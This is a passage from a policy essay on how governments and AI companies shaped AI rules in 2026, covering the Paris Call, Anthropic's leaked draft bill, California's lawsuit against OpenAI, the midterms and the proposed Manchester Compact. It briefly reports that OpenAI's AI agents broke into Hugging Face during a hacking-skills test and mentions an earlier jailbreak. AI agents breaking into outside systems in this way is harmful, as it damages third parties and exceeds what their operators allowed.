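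The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a shared public collection of results. This is quite close to the standards forum, except that the United States is not leading it or even taking part. Agreed formats would be useful because one laboratory's safety test can currently be hard to compare with another's, and a government that wants a second opinion may have to start from scratch.

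The document lists presidents and chief executives together as signatories, which is better evidence for Allen's comparison with nation-states than their sharing a lunch table. But its contents are evidence against the comparison. The signatories committed themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. A state that signs a treaty does not normally promise to obey another state's regulators. Macron had also used this format before. Governments and companies both supported the Paris Call on security in cyberspace that he launched in 2018, and hardly anyone then concluded that Microsoft had the status of a state.

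The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text calls for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call falls well short of the enforceable standards Brookings had urged in July.

Binding transparency rules under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August, but the EU delayed the law's requirements for high-risk uses by 16 months, Brookings reported. The delay was one of the more valuable things the industry got from any government in this period. European companies, including Mistral, had also asked for a pause, so the delay was a victory for them as well as for the American laboratories.

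### A leaked bill, a lawsuit and an election

The clearest attempt by a company to write the rules was a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, people who evaluate AI models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

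Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

A court hearing would certainly provide the fair and transparent process that Anthropic had asked for in June. But the words "imminent" and "catastrophic" set a high threshold. The jailbreak that led to the June order would probably not have met it, at least on Anthropic's account. A model that made large cyberattacks steadily easier might not meet it either, if no particular attack was close. Anthropic understandably wanted a high threshold after just losing its two best products for more than two weeks, but regulators often need to act before a danger becomes imminent.

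Companies routinely draft bills for legislators, and a good draft can save a congressional office a lot of work. Other people read Anthropic's draft and objected, and the company went back to it. If Congress had passed the bill quietly, that would have been strong evidence that a laboratory could write its own law.

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress to act, California sued OpenAI over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's AI agents had broken in during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state alleges inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". A week before the suit, OpenAI and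 Hugging Face had signed the Paris Call.

The allegations in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are unproven, and the case may take years or end in a settlement. But California could sue without OpenAI's consent or an international agreement, and a court could order the company to pay or to change its practices. OpenAI probably had less control over this lawsuit than over any other measure taken after Évian. States could lose the power to bring such cases if a federal bill overrides their laws, although it is unclear whether Anthropic's draft would have affected a case like this.

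The companies' money did not buy them a friendlier Congress either. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

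The result was not a referendum on AI. Transformer found little sign that the subject had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and a campaign group's candidates can lose because their party is having a bad year. The industry was also divided. Committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI had already supported opposing candidates in New York, so a defeat for one company's preferred candidate could benefit another company. But companies that could dictate policy would presumably have got better results from their spending.

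### Burnham's compact

After the summit, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, who had been at the lunch, as Britain's prime minister. On 30 November, Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

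Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee asked in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. There is a reasonable case for that order, since a British law alone would have little effect on models built in California. But negotiations among 19 countries, the EU and the African Union could take years, leaving Britain without its own law in the meantime.

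The G20 includes China, so the compact could cover the country that the Évian executives wanted to keep out. The Financial Stability Board also reports to the G20. At the end of August its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged authorities in a letter to G20 finance ministers to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

| Measure | Who started it | Who wrote or agreed to it | Who could enforce it |
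|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | The White House | The White House and the companies | Nobody directly, but the government has other ways to apply pressure |
| Draft bill, published 16 October | Anthropic | Anthropic | The courts, if Congress passed it |
| G7 ministers' statement, 20 October | France | France, after talks among the governments | Nobody |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Macron | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | Nobody |
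| Suit against OpenAI, 16 November | California | California | The courts |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Burnham | Nobody yet | Undecided |

Governments started five of the six. The companies agreed to two of those, the accord and the Paris Call, and nobody can directly enforce either. This gives the companies considerable influence, because a government that relies on consent has to offer terms they will accept. The companies wrote the remaining text themselves, but would have needed Congress to make it law.

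### More meetings with presidents

Leaders continued to court the executives. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, had sat beside Hassabis at Évian. On 24 July he held an AI summit in San Francisco, the companies' home city, rather than in Seoul. More than 230 people attended, including Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026), an article published by Lee's office.

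Lee used the event mainly to promote South Korea to investors and technology companies. The heads of Samsung, SK and Hyundai also attended. Lee's chief of staff for policy announced that Korean and foreign companies had agreed to pursue joint projects, including a semiconductor partnership worth $950 billion. Such totals often include spending companies had already planned, and agreements to pursue projects are not orders. The next day Lee met venture capitalists, and Korea's national pension fund signed preliminary agreements with six of their firms.

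Lee plainly thought the executives mattered, since he flew across the Pacific to meet them, but presidents have led trade missions for decades. He also had something the Americans needed, because Samsung and SK make much of the memory that AI chips require. He was in a better position than Ruto had been in June, or than most of the European leaders.

The AI for Good Global Commission gives executives a more regular place beside national leaders. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Benioff of Salesforce and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched it on 2 July. Brookings counts about 44 members and names the leaders of eight countries among them, including Estonia and Togo. None of the eight countries is in the G7. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and James Manyika of Google are also members. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people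 who are still offline, and that work gives the companies no say in who may release or use a frontier model.

### Cooperation and sovereignty at once

Bitter argued in July that the other G7 members intended both to work with the United States on AI and to become less dependent on it. At Évian they had agreed to share information and pursue common standards, but they were also spending on projects that could reduce their need for American technology. Bitter cited the EU's InvestAI programme, France's PROQCIMA, Britain's ProQure and Italy's signature of the Volta Declaration, and said that hundreds of billions of dollars were going towards reducing this dependence.

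The list makes the effort look more advanced than it is. PROQCIMA pays for the development of quantum computers, which would not have replaced Fable for a French company in June. InvestAI is more relevant because it is meant to finance large AI data centres, but its €200 billion is a target that depends heavily on private investors.

Bitter's main argument has nevertheless held up well. Canada signed the Paris Call with OpenAI and Anthropic, promoted a stability board and renewed its partnership with Britain within a few months of publishing a national strategy meant to strengthen its own AI industry. The EU joined Pax Silica three weeks after proposing a package on technological sovereignty. Neither had to give up one policy to pursue the other.

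The two policies also work on different timescales. New data centres take years to build, and until they are running, a European hospital that wants the best model will usually have to rent an American one. Cooperation provides access in the meantime. A country with a passable alternative at home can also ask for better terms, because it has less to lose if the talks fail. The policies would conflict later if Washington made access to American models conditional on buying American chips or adopting American standards. Mensch had warned the other leaders' countries about this on the day of the lunch.

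Bitter was less sure that both policies could last, and noted that it would be hard to claim universal legitimacy for a framework without China. Meanwhile, China was building a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish it, according to Brookings, nearly five times as many governments as signed the Paris Call.
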